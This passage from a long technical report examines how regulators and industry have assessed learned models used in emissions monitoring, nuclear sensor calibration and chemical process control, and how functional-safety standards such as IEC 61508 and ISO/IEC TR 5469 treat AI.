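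Once the alarm sounds, the mill reports the maximum rate. The procedure is practical but incomplete. Six inputs form 15 possible pairs, and the procedure covers only the five that include the worst single sensor, although a pair without that sensor could have a worse effect.

Each day, the mill also feeds the network a stored set of readings and confirms that the answer has not changed by more than 0.002 pounds per million Btu. This shows that nobody has altered the software, but not that the estimate is still right. Technicians can test an analyser every day with a gas of known composition, but they cannot run that test on a program.

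EPA was concerned about this gap because no training covers every condition. Its examples include upsets and sticky valves, which can change the emissions without changing the network's estimate. It also pointed out that the software cannot distinguish strange readings caused by a broken sensor from those caused by a kind of operation missing from the training data.

In the field studies at two gas turbines, portable analysers were about as accurate as certified ones at concentrations of 3 parts per million or more. EPA therefore required the mill, from May 2006, to check each network against a direct measurement every month during the ozone season (May to September), in at least three 20-minute runs. The network's average must be within 10% of the measured average, or within 0.020 pounds per million Btu for a low-emitting unit. Each audit should take place under different operating conditions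 from the last. EPA chose monthly audits as a compromise between daily and quarterly ones, and estimated that the extra audits would cost $13,700 a year for the two units. A longer test of at least nine runs is also required once or twice a year.

If the network fails an audit, or if ageing or a modification significantly changes the emissions, the mill must retrain it and test it again at low, middle and high load, with at least 30 runs at each. The mill has 60 operating days or 180 calendar days to do this, whichever ends first, and reports substitute values in the meantime. EPA settled on 30 runs after reanalysing data from the two turbines and finding that most 30-point samples passed the same tests as the full sets of 720 and 830 hours. The owner therefore has a defined and affordable way to produce the new evidence that a retrained network needs.

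### Combinations of inputs at Oswald

In 2012 the owner of the Oswald power station in Arkansas asked to replace the certified analysers on seven gas turbines with Pavilion8, a later Pavilion product. EPA granted the petition, with conditions, in *Request for Approval of Alternative Monitoring Systems* (2012). The agency describes how the software learned from sensor data but does not name the type of model, so Oswald is a less certain example of neural network monitoring than Mahrt.

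All seven systems passed all three tests, with between 652 and 691 paired hours each and correlations from 0.83 to 0.96. The paperwork again contains errors. The comparison is dated 2010 in the text and 2011 in the tables, and the figures labelled as variances are evidently average readings, because subtracting one from the other gives almost exactly the printed average differences.

Over the whole test, each system was within 6% of its analyser on average. Readings for single hours were much less accurate. Their differences from the analyser had a standard deviation of 16% to 40% of the average reading, depending on the turbine. A few unusual hours, such as start-ups, may account for much of this spread.

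The main advance over Mahrt is in the envelope. At Oswald the permitted ranges all start at zero, so on their own they exclude very little. On six of the turbines, gas flow may be anything up to 504,000 cubic feet an hour, and the flow of steam they inject to reduce NOx may be anything up to its maximum. Full gas flow with no steam would satisfy both ranges, but the turbine would probably emit far more NOx than usual, and the software's training data might not include an example.

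EPA therefore required the software to search its training data every minute for a similar combination of the critical inputs, with a tolerance of at most 5% of each input's range. If it finds none, that minute's data are invalid, even if every input is within its own range. If too many minutes are invalid, the whole hour is invalid, and the owner must report 0.700 pounds per million Btu for it. That is about seven times the average reading on six of the turbines and 25 times the average on the seventh.

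Dividing the range of each of six inputs into 5% steps gives 20⁶ = 64 million combinations, but a month of continuous operation produces only about 43,000 one-minute records. The rule is workable because a turbine's inputs move together, so normal operation covers only a small share of the combinations. EPA also extended the monthly audits to the whole year.

### A general specification and present use

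Subpart E requires a separate petition for each plant or class of units. For several other federal air rules, EPA has a general standard for systems installed after 24 April 2009. Its current text, *Performance Specification 16* (2023), requires far less data. An owner who must show continual compliance with an emission limit makes at least 27 comparisons with a reference measurement, nine at each of three operating levels, and applies the same three kinds of statistical test as under Subpart E. Each comparison takes 21 minutes, so the minimum is less than ten hours of measurement. An owner who only reports when emissions exceed a limit needs nine comparisons and no statistical tests. After these initial comparisons, the standard requires daily sensor checks, quarterly audits and a longer test every year.

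The specification also addresses the problem with oxygen at Mahrt. EPA waives the correlation test if the plant cannot vary its emissions enough for the test to work, but the waiver lapses if the measured values vary by more than 30% in a later yearly test.

EPA's documentation rules require the owner to state the assumptions behind a model derived from physical principles, or to make the training data available for a model fitted to data. Nobody has to explain the individual weights, so the rules avoid the problem of tracing weights to requirements. EPA also uses "certify" to mean that an owner has passed these tests, which is a weaker sense than the formal finding it made for Mahrt.

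Few plants have gone through the Subpart E procedure. EPA's *Part 75 Petition Responses* (2025), a list of its decisions, includes approvals of predictive systems for 25 units at six plants but does not identify which use neural networks. The most recent new approval is Oswald's. The list includes denials of other requests, but none of a predictive system. EPA still handles petitions about systems it has already approved. In May 2025, its *Request for Changes to the PEMS Approval* (2025) answered a 2019 petition about quality checks for eight units at the T.H. Wharton power plant. Plants that rely on Performance Specification 16 do not need a Subpart E petition, so the list gives little indication of how common the technology is overall.

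### Why EPA could accept it

The proof for the fuel gauge depended on the accuracy of the tank model. The Mahrt mill compared its network with a direct measurement of the gas and could repeat the comparison at any time. Nobody needed to prove how the network would behave between the test points, because a serious drift would probably show up in a later audit.

An audit takes about an hour, so a fault could go unnoticed for weeks. EPA could tolerate this because a fault would produce a wrong entry in an account, which people can correct. Its conditions do not even require the mill to revise figures from before a failed audit, since substitute values apply only from the hour the audit fails.

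The worst-case rule gives the owner a reason to stay inside the envelope, repair sensors and retrain the network promptly. It also means the regulator doesn't have to predict what the network would do in unfamiliar conditions. Within the envelope, though, the owner saves money when the network underestimates emissions. That is why the bias test checks only for underestimates and why EPA wanted regular direct measurements.

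EPA approved the network for keeping pollution records, which is not a finding that it is safe. The agency had no need to consider what a wrong reading might cause, because the network does not control the turbine. The permitted errors are suited to record-keeping. On the cleanest turbine at Oswald, the audit tolerance of 0.020 pounds per million Btu is about 70% of the average reading. Errors that large matter little to a trading programme when emissions are so low, but they would be unacceptable in a shutdown system that had to act on a single reading. A network that checks sensors in a nuclear plant can also be compared with physical measurements, but its mistakes could affect the reactor's safety margins. A network that controls a plant can do harm before anyone has made the comparison.

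## Checking sensors in nuclear plants: a conditional approval

Nuclear engineers have proposed using a model to check instruments, the reverse of the Mahrt mill, where an instrument checks the network. The model estimates what each sensor should be reading, and if the actual reading agrees, technicians skip that sensor's routine calibration. A wrong estimate could therefore leave a faulty sensor in the system that shuts down the reactor. The NRC accepted the idea in 2000, subject to 14 requirements. US plants began to use it only after a second approval in 2021, which covered a method that does not learn from data.

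### Why plants want to calibrate less often

A reactor protection system compares measurements, such as coolant pressure, with fixed limits called setpoints and shuts down the reactor if a measurement crosses its setpoint. The measurements come from transmitters, which turn a pressure, level or flow into an electrical signal. Transmitters can drift over time, so engineers choose each setpoint with a margin that allows for some drift. To confirm that the drift stays within this allowance, technicians traditionally calibrate every safety-related transmitter once per fuel cycle, about every 18 to 24 months.

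Fewer than 5% of the instruments that technicians calibrate need correction, according to *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a study that University of Tennessee researchers wrote for the NRC. Calibration can also cause faults. *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments* (Hashemian, 2006) reports that operators introduced errors into about 5% of the transmitters at Britain's Sizewell B plant during an outage. At some plants, technicians have left valves closed in the pipes that connect transmitters to the process.

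On-line monitoring uses readings that the plant's computer already collects. A model estimates each transmitter's signal, and the difference between the reading and the estimate is the "residual". If the residual exceeds a limit, technicians calibrate the transmitter at the next opportunity.

### Three models that learn from plant data

The second volume of the NRC study examines three learned models, whose behaviour comes from records of normal operation. Only one of them is a neural network.

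An autoassociative neural network learns to reproduce its own inputs. The signals pass through a layer with fewer neurons than there are sensors, so the network cannot copy each reading and has to learn how the readings are related. Autoassociative kernel regression keeps a library of past records and averages them, giving more weight to those that resemble the current readings. The multivariate state estimation technique (MSET) also compares current readings with stored ones, but adjusts the weights for similarities among the stored records.

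A small example shows how kernel regression works. Suppose a plant has sensors for steam flow, feedwater flow and turbine pressure, all scaled to read 100 at full power. The library holds three records, in which all three sensors read 90, 95 and 100. The weight of each record is

w = exp(−d² ÷ 2h²)

where d is the distance between the record and the current readings, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Let h be 5.

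The plant is running at 95, but the steam flow sensor has drifted and reads 98. The squared distances to the three records are 114, 9 and 54, which give weights of 0.10, 0.84 and 0.34. The estimate for every sensor is then

(0.10 × 90 + 0.84 × 95 + 0.34 × 100) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 95.9

The right answer is 95. The drifting sensor has raised its own estimate, because its reading made the current state look more like the record at 100. Its residual is therefore only 2.1, although it has drifted by 3. With an alarm limit of 2.5, it would have to drift by about 3.6 to trigger the alarm. The two healthy sensors also appear to read 0.9 too low.

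Engineers can avoid this by leaving a sensor's own reading out of its estimate. The other two sensors both read 95, so the estimate becomes 95 and the residual is the full 3. But this requires a separate comparison for every sensor, and each estimate uses less information. An autoassociative network can have the same weakness as kernel regression, because the faulty reading is one of its inputs.

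The model also works only within the range of values stored in its library. If the plant ran at 105 with three healthy sensors, the estimate would be almost exactly 100, because it is an average of stored values and cannot exceed the highest one. All three sensors would appear to read 5 too high. The model therefore needs an operating envelope, as the network at Mahrt does.

### The 14 requirements of 2000

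The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, formed a working group with utilities in 1994 to seek approval for on-line monitoring. It made a first submission to the NRC in 1995 and a detailed one in 1998. In July 2000 the NRC accepted the general concept of on-line monitoring for safety-related instruments. It did not review or endorse either of the two algorithms in EPRI's report, and left the choice of algorithm to each plant.

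The approval did not let any plant change its calibration schedule. Each one still had to apply to amend its Technical Specifications, the part of the licence that sets how often technicians must check instruments. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reproduces the requirements that an application had to address:

| No. | What the plant had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Show that the method's weaknesses have an insignificant effect on safety, and put numerical bounds on all uncertainty in the model's estimates |
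| 2 | Exclude instruments that normally read at the top or bottom of their range, unless it can justify including them |
| 3 | Use an algorithm that can tell instrument drift from a real change in the process, and that compensates for noise and unstable conditions, or make up for any shortfall with procedures |
| 4 | Add an allowance for checking an instrument at only one operating point |
| 5 | Calculate the limits for "acceptable", "needs calibration" and "inoperable" consistently with its setpoint calculations |
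| 6, 7 | Set the limits so that an acceptable residual gives high confidence (95%/95%) that drift is within the amount the setpoint calculations assume |
| 8 | List in the Technical Specifications the deviation at which an instrument counts as inoperable |
| 9 | Show that all these limits satisfy the assumptions of the safety analysis |
| 10 | Confirm that the system fits the plant's licence and keeps several layers of defence against instrument failure |
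| 11 | Keep the monitoring equipment isolated from the safety instruments |
| 12 | Apply nuclear quality assurance to the engineering work, the algorithm and the software |
| 13 | Control the data-collection equipment and any changes to the software |
| 14 | Test all functions with simulated signals of known accuracy before first use and before each scheduled check |

The plant also had to keep calibrating at least one transmitter from each redundant group (transmitters that measure the same quantity) every fuel cycle, and rotate through the group so that no transmitter went more than eight years without calibration.

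Requirements 1 and 6 are the hardest for a learned model. "95%/95%" conventionally means 95% confidence that a limit holds in at least 95% of cases. Suppose the setpoint calculation in the example allows a drift of 3 points. That drift produces a residual of only 2.1, so 2.1 is the highest residual limit the plant could use even if the estimates had no random error. If random error can shift an estimate by 0.8 in either direction, the limit falls to about 1.3. A model with more uncertainty needs an even tighter limit, so technicians have to calibrate many healthy transmitters, and eventually the plant saves nothing by using the model.

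EPRI chose MSET for trials at several plants. In December 2002 Argonne National Laboratory was still working on the uncertainty analysis that requirement 1 called for.

Requirements 2 and 4 deal with a gap in the data. A reactor spends most of its time at steady power, so a transmitter gives nearly the same reading for months. It can be accurate at that reading but wrong near the setpoint, which the process may never reach in normal operation. EPRI used past calibration records to estimate how large this error could be, and reduced the permitted residual to allow for it.

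Requirement 11 keeps the model from interfering with the protection system. In EPRI's trials, the monitoring software read files from the plant's data archive and had no connection to the safety circuits, so it could not trip the reactor or stop a trip. It could still cause harm indirectly if a wrong estimate led technicians to leave a bad transmitter in place.

### What the NRC's researchers studied

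The three volumes of the Tennessee study, known as NUREG/CR-6895, came out between 2006 and 2008. The NRC wanted its reviewers to have the technical details they would need when plants applied, and stated that the study did not endorse any method. The researchers called model uncertainty "one of the most critical issues" for acceptance. They wrote that without a known uncertainty, nobody could have confidence in the predictions, and using them to extend calibration intervals would be pointless. They derived uncertainty equations for all three models, analytically and by repeated random simulation, and compared the results on simulated and real plant data.

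The third volume of the NRC study contains seven case studies. One concerns readings outside the training range, and another faulty training data, including records from a sensor that was stuck or had already drifted. Faulty records are a particular problem here because the model treats any error they share as normal. If the steam flow sensor had read 3 too high in every stored record, the model would show no residual. The other case studies cover noisy signals and design choices, such as how many past records to store.

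Learned models also have an important advantage in detecting drift shared by all the sensors that measure the same quantity. If a plant estimates a pressure by averaging its transmitters and they all drift up by 3, the average rises by 3 and every residual stays at zero. A model that also uses temperatures and flows may reveal that the pressure no longer fits the other readings. According to the first volume of the study, methods based only on redundant sensors cannot detect this common drift during operation, and models of different but related sensors seemed to be the preferred approach at the time.

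### Why US plants held back

By the end of 2006, no US plant had used the NRC's approval to extend its calibration intervals. Hashemian gives two reasons. Many plants had moved calibration work out of refuelling outages about 15 years earlier, so doing less of it would not shorten an outage. Each plant would also have to pay for its own application, with no certainty of success.

Only the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina had applied. The public file, NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station License Amendment Request* (2006), dates from February 2006. Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a company that sells on-line monitoring, later described a 2006 application without naming the plant, but it was almost certainly V.C. Summer, the only applicant. According to AMS, the application addressed all 14 requirements, the NRC asked questions about some of the answers, and the plant withdrew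 the application in the middle of the year after meetings with the agency.

The withdrawal shows that the 2000 approval left a lot unsettled. It was not a refusal, and it does not show that the NRC objected to a learned model. In the AMS project summary *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, Shumaker says the industry found a few of the requirements too restrictive and too expensive. Rick Rusaw of EPRI, who had worked at V.C. Summer, told Nuclear Engineering International that most US plants would also get a low return because they have relatively few instruments.

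### Sizewell B uses averages

The digital protection system at Sizewell B, on the east coast of England, has a complete analogue backup with its own sensors. Hashemian counts about 500 transmitters in the plant's reactor protection system, compared with about 100 at a typical plant of the same type. There are usually four to eight for each quantity measured.

With that many transmitters, the owner, British Energy, did not need a learned model. The software averages the readings from transmitters that measure the same quantity and calculates how far each reading is from the average. Hashemian states that the project used averaging instead of neural networks or other models fitted to data. He considers averaging simple and its uncertainty easy to calculate. For example, if four transmitters have independent errors of typical size 1, engineers can calculate without any training data that the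 average has a typical error of about 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5.

British Energy began the project in 2001 with about 200 transmitters. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then Britain's nuclear regulator, approved the method with conditions. The company had to develop its own expertise instead of depending on a contractor, human analysts had to take part in each decision, and technicians had to inspect the equipment regularly. In the first outage under the new system, the plant skipped calibration for 70% of the eligible transmitters. It could have skipped another 10% but calibrated them as a precaution. The company expected eventually to save about $5 million per fuel cycle by shortening outages.

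Technicians also calibrated transmitters by hand, so engineers could check the method against their results. NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, written for the later AMS application, gives the comparison:

| Result | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and manual calibration agreed | 81.8% |
| Monitoring reported drift, but manual calibration found none that needed correcting | 17.7% |
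| Manual calibration found a fault that monitoring had missed | About 0.5% |

The cases in the middle row are wasted work, while those in the last row matter for safety. The half a percent in the last row is a share of all calibrations, most of which involved healthy transmitters, so it understates how often monitoring missed a transmitter that needed attention. Hashemian reports that typically less than about 5% of transmitters of these types lose their calibration in one cycle. If that rate applies here, monitoring missed at least one in ten of those that needed attention. In its draft, the NRC considers the misses acceptable because conventional calibration would have introduced more errors over the same period. Some of the apparent misses may have been mistakes in the manual calibration.

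### The method that the NRC approved in 2021

AMS, which had carried out the Sizewell work, applied to the NRC in July 2020 for approval of a new generic method. During an audit in January 2021, NRC staff pointed out that many algorithms could produce the estimates, including autoassociative neural networks, kernel regression and MSET, and asked which one AMS was using. AMS (2021) replied that it was seeking approval only for simple averaging and "parity space" averaging. Any plant that wanted another technique would have to identify it in its own application.

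Parity space averaging checks which transmitters agree before it averages their readings. Suppose four transmitters read 98, 95, 95 and 95, and the first is faulty. A simple average gives 95.75, because the faulty reading pulls the estimate towards itself, as in kernel regression, and so deviates from it by only 2.25. If the permitted disagreement is 2, the first transmitter agrees with none of the others, and parity space averaging excludes it. The average is then 95, and the faulty reading deviates from it by the full 3. This calculation involves no training, so the approved method does not use a learned model.

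NRC staff worried most about common drift, where several sensors drift together. They knew of a US plant where this had happened to three out of four sensors. If four transmitters read 98, 98, 98 and 95, for example, and only the last was right, the software would reject the correct one. The staff also cited six pressure switches that had all shifted in the same direction because of their design. AMS replied that the switches were a different kind of device, and that there was no common drift in transmitters in Sizewell's records from 2002 to 2017 or in earlier data from more than 40 plants.

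The staff objected that these records came from transmitters that technicians had calibrated often. The records therefore could not show how transmitters would behave over much longer periods, or justify an unlimited interval between calibrations. The solution was a "backstop", a maximum time that a group of transmitters may run before technicians calibrate at least one of them. Groups that seem more likely to drift together get a shorter backstop.

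The NRC's draft evaluation found that drift monitoring could identify 31 of 35 known ways in which transmitters fail. It also required each plant to address five matters in its application:

- the changes to its Technical Specifications
- the source of any calibration error
- the effect on earlier decisions to drop response-time tests
- its use of backstops
- any drift limit that differs from AMS's method

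If a plant cannot learn enough about a transmitter's accuracy near its setpoint during normal operation, it has to leave that transmitter out and keep calibrating it on schedule.

In its final evaluation of 11 August 2021, the NRC approved the method with conditions that were less strict than in 2000. Plants no longer have to calibrate one transmitter from each group every fuel cycle, and AMS advertises intervals of 12 or more cycles. Twelve cycles of 18 months make 18 years, which is longer than the 15 years of Sizewell data. Sizewell's own rules allowed at most eight years between calibrations of any transmitter. The longest intervals therefore depend on extrapolation, and the backstops have to compensate for the missing data.

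US plants have applied to use the method this time. In September 2022 the operator of Vogtle 1 and 2 in Georgia met the NRC to discuss a planned application based on the AMS method, according to the agency's meeting notice (NRC, 2022). AMS has since reported approved amendments for six reactor units and applications for another 11.

### Learned models and reactor safety today

Regulators have begun to prepare for AI, so far mostly with guidance and research, but none of the steps described here approves a particular system. The NRC's web page *Artificial Intelligence* lists a September 2024 paper in which the US, Canadian and British regulators set out principles for using AI safely and securely in nuclear applications. In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment of gaps in its regulatory framework for AI, and it held a public workshop on the results in September 2025. As of November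 2025, the agency planned to develop the framework further over the following year.

More ambitious uses remain experimental. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, for the first time in the United States. Automatic control does not require a learned model, and adjusting power is a different job from shutting a reactor down in an emergency. *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes an AI assistant for plant staff, but advising staff is not a reactor safety function either.

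No learned model is known to perform a safety function at a power reactor today. Sizewell B and the US plants that follow the AMS method use averages, and Hashemian describes the techniques in France as similar to Sizewell's. An unreported case could exist, because regulators do not publish every decision. Even if a US plant used a learned model to check its transmitters, the model would only help decide when to calibrate them, and the conventional protection system would still be responsible for shutting down the reactor.

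The NRC has not ruled out learned models for that narrower job. They would be most useful where a plant has only one or two sensors for a quantity, since averaging needs at least three. British Energy planned to use other modelling techniques for such sensors on the steam side of Sizewell B, outside the reactor's primary system. A US plant that wanted to use a model this way for safety-related transmitters would have to justify the model and its uncertainty in its own application.

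## Neural controllers behind an independent safety system in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have gone further than using models to check a reactor's sensors. They let learned models adjust flows and temperatures without asking an authority to certify them. They argue that the controller needs no safety credit, which is the share of a required risk reduction that a safety analysis attributes to a component, because separate alarms, shutdown systems and relief valves must prevent an accident whatever the controller does. Engineers already relied on this argument for conventional controllers. It holds only if the controller does not fail too often, which is hard to show for a neural network.

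### Multiplying the layers

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. If a controller fault lets in too much steam, the pressure rises and the vessel could burst. An alarm first prompts an operator to cut the steam by hand. If that fails, a shutdown system with its own sensor, logic and valve closes the steam line. The last layer is a mechanical relief valve that opens under pressure. Plants also have interlocks, which block an action such as start-up until certain conditions hold.

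A layers-of-protection analysis multiplies the frequency of the fault by the chance that each layer fails. Suppose the company will tolerate one burst in a million years. The controller causes a dangerous pressure rise once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in 10, and the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail on one demand in 100. For the shutdown system, that is the limit for SIL 2. The frequency of a burst is then

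0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

which just meets the target. The three layers reduce the risk 100,000 times, and the controller contributes nothing to that reduction. An engineer can therefore replace the controller with a neural network, leave the layers as they are, and apparently never need to look inside the network.

But the first number in the calculation depends on the controller. The table repeats the calculation for a network that causes a dangerous pressure rise twice a year.

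| What has failed so far | Conventional controller | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Once in 10 years | Twice a year |
| Controller and operator | Once in 100 years | Once in 5 years |
| Controller, operator and shutdown system | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 500 years |
| All of these and the relief valve | Once in 1 million years | Once in 50,000 years |

The vessel bursts 20 times as often, even though the layers work as well as before. A controller with no safety credit must still meet a limit on its failure rate, which in this example is one dangerous fault in ten years.

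IEC 61508 partly addresses the problem. For a controller not built as a safety system, an analyst may not assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. This limit prevents a company from claiming too much reliability for a good controller, but it does not show that a neural network achieves that rate.

A company that doubts its network can assume a pessimistic failure rate and strengthen the protection layers. In the example, the shutdown system could then fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, which means moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The company could instead limit how far the network may move the steam valve, so that few of the network's faults become dangerous. This limit resembles the monitors on the F-15, and engineers would have to justify it as a separate layer.

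The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose one in ten of the conventional controller's dangerous faults comes from a stuck pressure sensor, and the alarm and the shutdown system use the same sensor. Once in 100 years, a stuck sensor would then leave only the relief valve to prevent a burst. The vessel would burst about once in 10,000 years from this cause alone, even without a neural network.

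A network can also place new kinds of demand on the safety system. Engineers size a relief valve for the events they expect, such as a loss of cooling, but a network may combine valve positions in ways that no operator has tried. Installing a network is therefore a reason to repeat the hazard analysis, even if the safety equipment stays the same.

### Neural control in the 1990s

Neural networks entered process control largely through model predictive control. This type of controller uses a model to predict how the plant will respond to several possible moves, chooses the best move, applies it briefly, measures the result and starts again. Say a column is at 84 °C and should be at 85 °C. If the model predicts 84.4, 85.0 and 85.7 °C for 1%, 2% and 3% more steam, the controller chooses 2%. Many processes respond nonlinearly, so in the 1990s engineers began using neural networks as the model.

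Frequent measurement lets a neural controller correct small prediction errors. A large error, for instance in conditions missing from the training data, can lead to a harmful move before the next measurement reveals the error. Most neural controllers had a further safeguard, because they only passed target values to conventional controllers, which moved the valves.

Sorin, Broussard and Roblin (2001), in *Industrial process control using neural networks*, name verifying stability as one of the technology's problems, but say that many other adaptive control circuits have the same difficulty.

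*Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox and colleagues, 2001) reports on a two-year investigation by the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, the computer services company EDS and 24 international companies based in Britain. The projects included detecting faults in a vitrification process, which turns material into glass, and predictive control of a petrol engine. Lennox and colleagues concluded that networks can improve monitoring and control, but that engineers have to assess the gain case by case and many applications may not justify a network. This also matters for safety, because a small gain in efficiency is a poor reason to accept more demands on the shutdown system.

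In the same year, Paulo Lisboa reviewed safety-related uses of neural networks for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cite the review and write that these networks had only advisory roles, because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument. Networks could still have been running process controls, which plants did not classify as safety functions. Limiting a network to an advisory role also gives less protection if operators usually follow the advice, since bad advice then puts demands on the same safety layers as a bad controller.

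Kurd and Kelly say a safety case for a neural network would have to show that the network performs its intended function, behaves predictably and repeatably even as it learns, tolerates faulty inputs, and never produces a hazardous output. The plants don't have to show any of this because they leave the network out of the safety case.

### A learned controller at a Japanese chemical plant

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, a learned controller ran part of a distillation column at a plant owned by the Japanese chemical company JSR. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied it, describes this as the first time AI had directly set the valves in a chemical plant. The controller, FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), uses reinforcement learning, as Boeing's collision avoidance networks did. It uses kernel functions, like the kernel regression in the nuclear studies,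 and is not a neural network in the usual sense. The safety question is the same, because its behaviour also comes from training.

Conventional controllers could not handle this part of the column, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points. The controller had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

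The companies introduced the controller in steps:

1. They built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it.
2. They compared its decisions with past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred.
3. They gave it live data and checked whether it was stable, whether the product would meet the specification and whether veteran operators agreed with its instructions.
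4. They connected it to the plant's control system, kept the existing interlocks and other safety functions, and planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

The controller then ran for 840 hours with essentially no human intervention. After a maintenance shutdown the test resumed, and in March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of operation with no problems, although outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The controller cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40% compared with manual control. The same model remained in use after the plant was modified. At the Mahrt paper mill, by contrast, the owner would have had to retrain and retest the network after a modification that significantly changed emissions.

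This is good evidence that the controller works and saves energy, but weaker evidence about how often it fails dangerously, which the layers calculation needs. Even a full year without a dangerous fault rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year. Demonstrating the one fault in ten years assumed in the example would take about 30 years of fault-free operation. The companies also do not report how often alarms or interlocks acted during the test, although plants normally record such events. Yokogawa lists "same safety as conventional systems" among the controller's benefits, but attributes this to the controller's robustness and its direct link to existing control systems rather than to a measured failure rate.

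The controller should be compared with a human operator. If it makes fewer mistakes than tired operators did, it reduces the demands on the safety system and the plant becomes safer. However, operators who only watch may lose the skill to respond to alarms. If they missed one alarm in five instead of one in ten, the accident frequency in the example would double. The plant may lose some of that skill even without the controller, since ENEOS Materials cites the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for using AI.

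The company that runs the plant decided to adopt the controller. Neither company mentions applying to an authority for approval of it, so the case belongs under "never applied for". Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry selected the project for an industrial safety subsidy, but that did not approve the controller. In 2020 the Japanese government also published guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety, which do not certify controllers either. A company that follows them starts from what the plant needs from the AI and works down to properties of the data and the model, such as whether the training data covers the expected conditions.

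### How to read the entry in IEC 61508

The argument for neural controllers in process plants assumes that AI stays out of the safety functions, where IEC 61508 applies. People have read the standard's position on AI in at least three ways. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises it as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and describes AI as previously forbidden in the industry it examines. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, says the standard contains no usable information on AI.

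KAN's reading is closest to the text. The "not recommended" entry applies only to fault correction and appears in a table of software architecture techniques, alongside methods such as error-detecting codes and retrying a failed operation. As Analog Devices points out, another part of the standard describes AI as an efficient support for supervisory actions in diverse channels of a system. The entry still matters in practice, because a developer who has to persuade an assessor has no recommended method to cite.

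### A controller outside the safety function can still matter

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, to help fill the gap. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Part of the safety system, with (A1) or without (A2) the possibility of automated decisions |
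| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with the same distinction |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods are known for Class III. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

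The example of level C in TR 5469 is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. That describes a process controller well, even one given no safety credit. At level C, a Class II controller must meet additional requirements, a Class III controller has no known route to acceptance, and neither may learn in service. A plant operator who gives the controller no safety credit would prefer level D, where any class of technology is acceptable and even online learning is possible.

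According to a note, level C covers techniques whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The network in the example failed twice a year and raised the risk to 20 times the target, so it does not clearly belong at level C either.

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) objects that TR 5469's description of AI does not fit adaptive controllers such as the one on NASA's F-15. In the passage Ladkin quotes, a model stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm queries it, for example to make a prediction. A neural controller both stores the knowledge and sends commands to the equipment, so a wrong command can cause harm directly. The objection is now somewhat weaker, because the published text of TR 5469 no longer contains this description. It instead distinguishes a model from the parameters that training gives it, which suits a neural controller better.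 The report also discusses how a conventional safety function can limit an AI controller's output, and warns that limits set too tightly remove the benefit of using AI.

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. As Ladkin notes, though, courts and other organisations may still treat such documents as evidence of accepted practice.

### The next edition

A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to succeed the report. According to BSI, the British standards body, the specification keeps the same scope, including the use of conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI. Its third part, which gives examples of application, was still a draft when a comment period closed in April 2026, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute.

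The new edition of IEC 61508 will depend on this specification, TS 22440. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) records that voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 and lists a clarification on AI among the main changes. Under BSI's published draft scope for Part 1, the standard will apply as it stands to Class I software and in combination with TS 22440 to Class II software. It will not cover Class III software, although developers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of Part 3, on software, leaves the status of Classes II and III unclear because the sentence that mentions them is incomplete.

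It is also unclear whether the "not recommended" entry will be kept. The committee was reviewing it when TR 5469 came out, but the entry does not appear in IEC's list of the main changes to Part 3. Even if it is removed, a developer will still need evidence for each safety function that uses AI.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, offers guidance in the meantime. It organises the evidence under ten "pillars of assurance", including hazard analysis, data, security, human factors and maintenance. The IET acknowledges that AI development does not follow the methods in conventional safety standards, so developers need alternative safety arguments, and that there is no agreed good practice yet. It recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe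 and the uncertainty is large. For a process controller, that would mean assuming a high failure rate at first and lowering that estimate only after the plant's own records of alarms and shutdowns justify it.

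## What testing and statistics can establish

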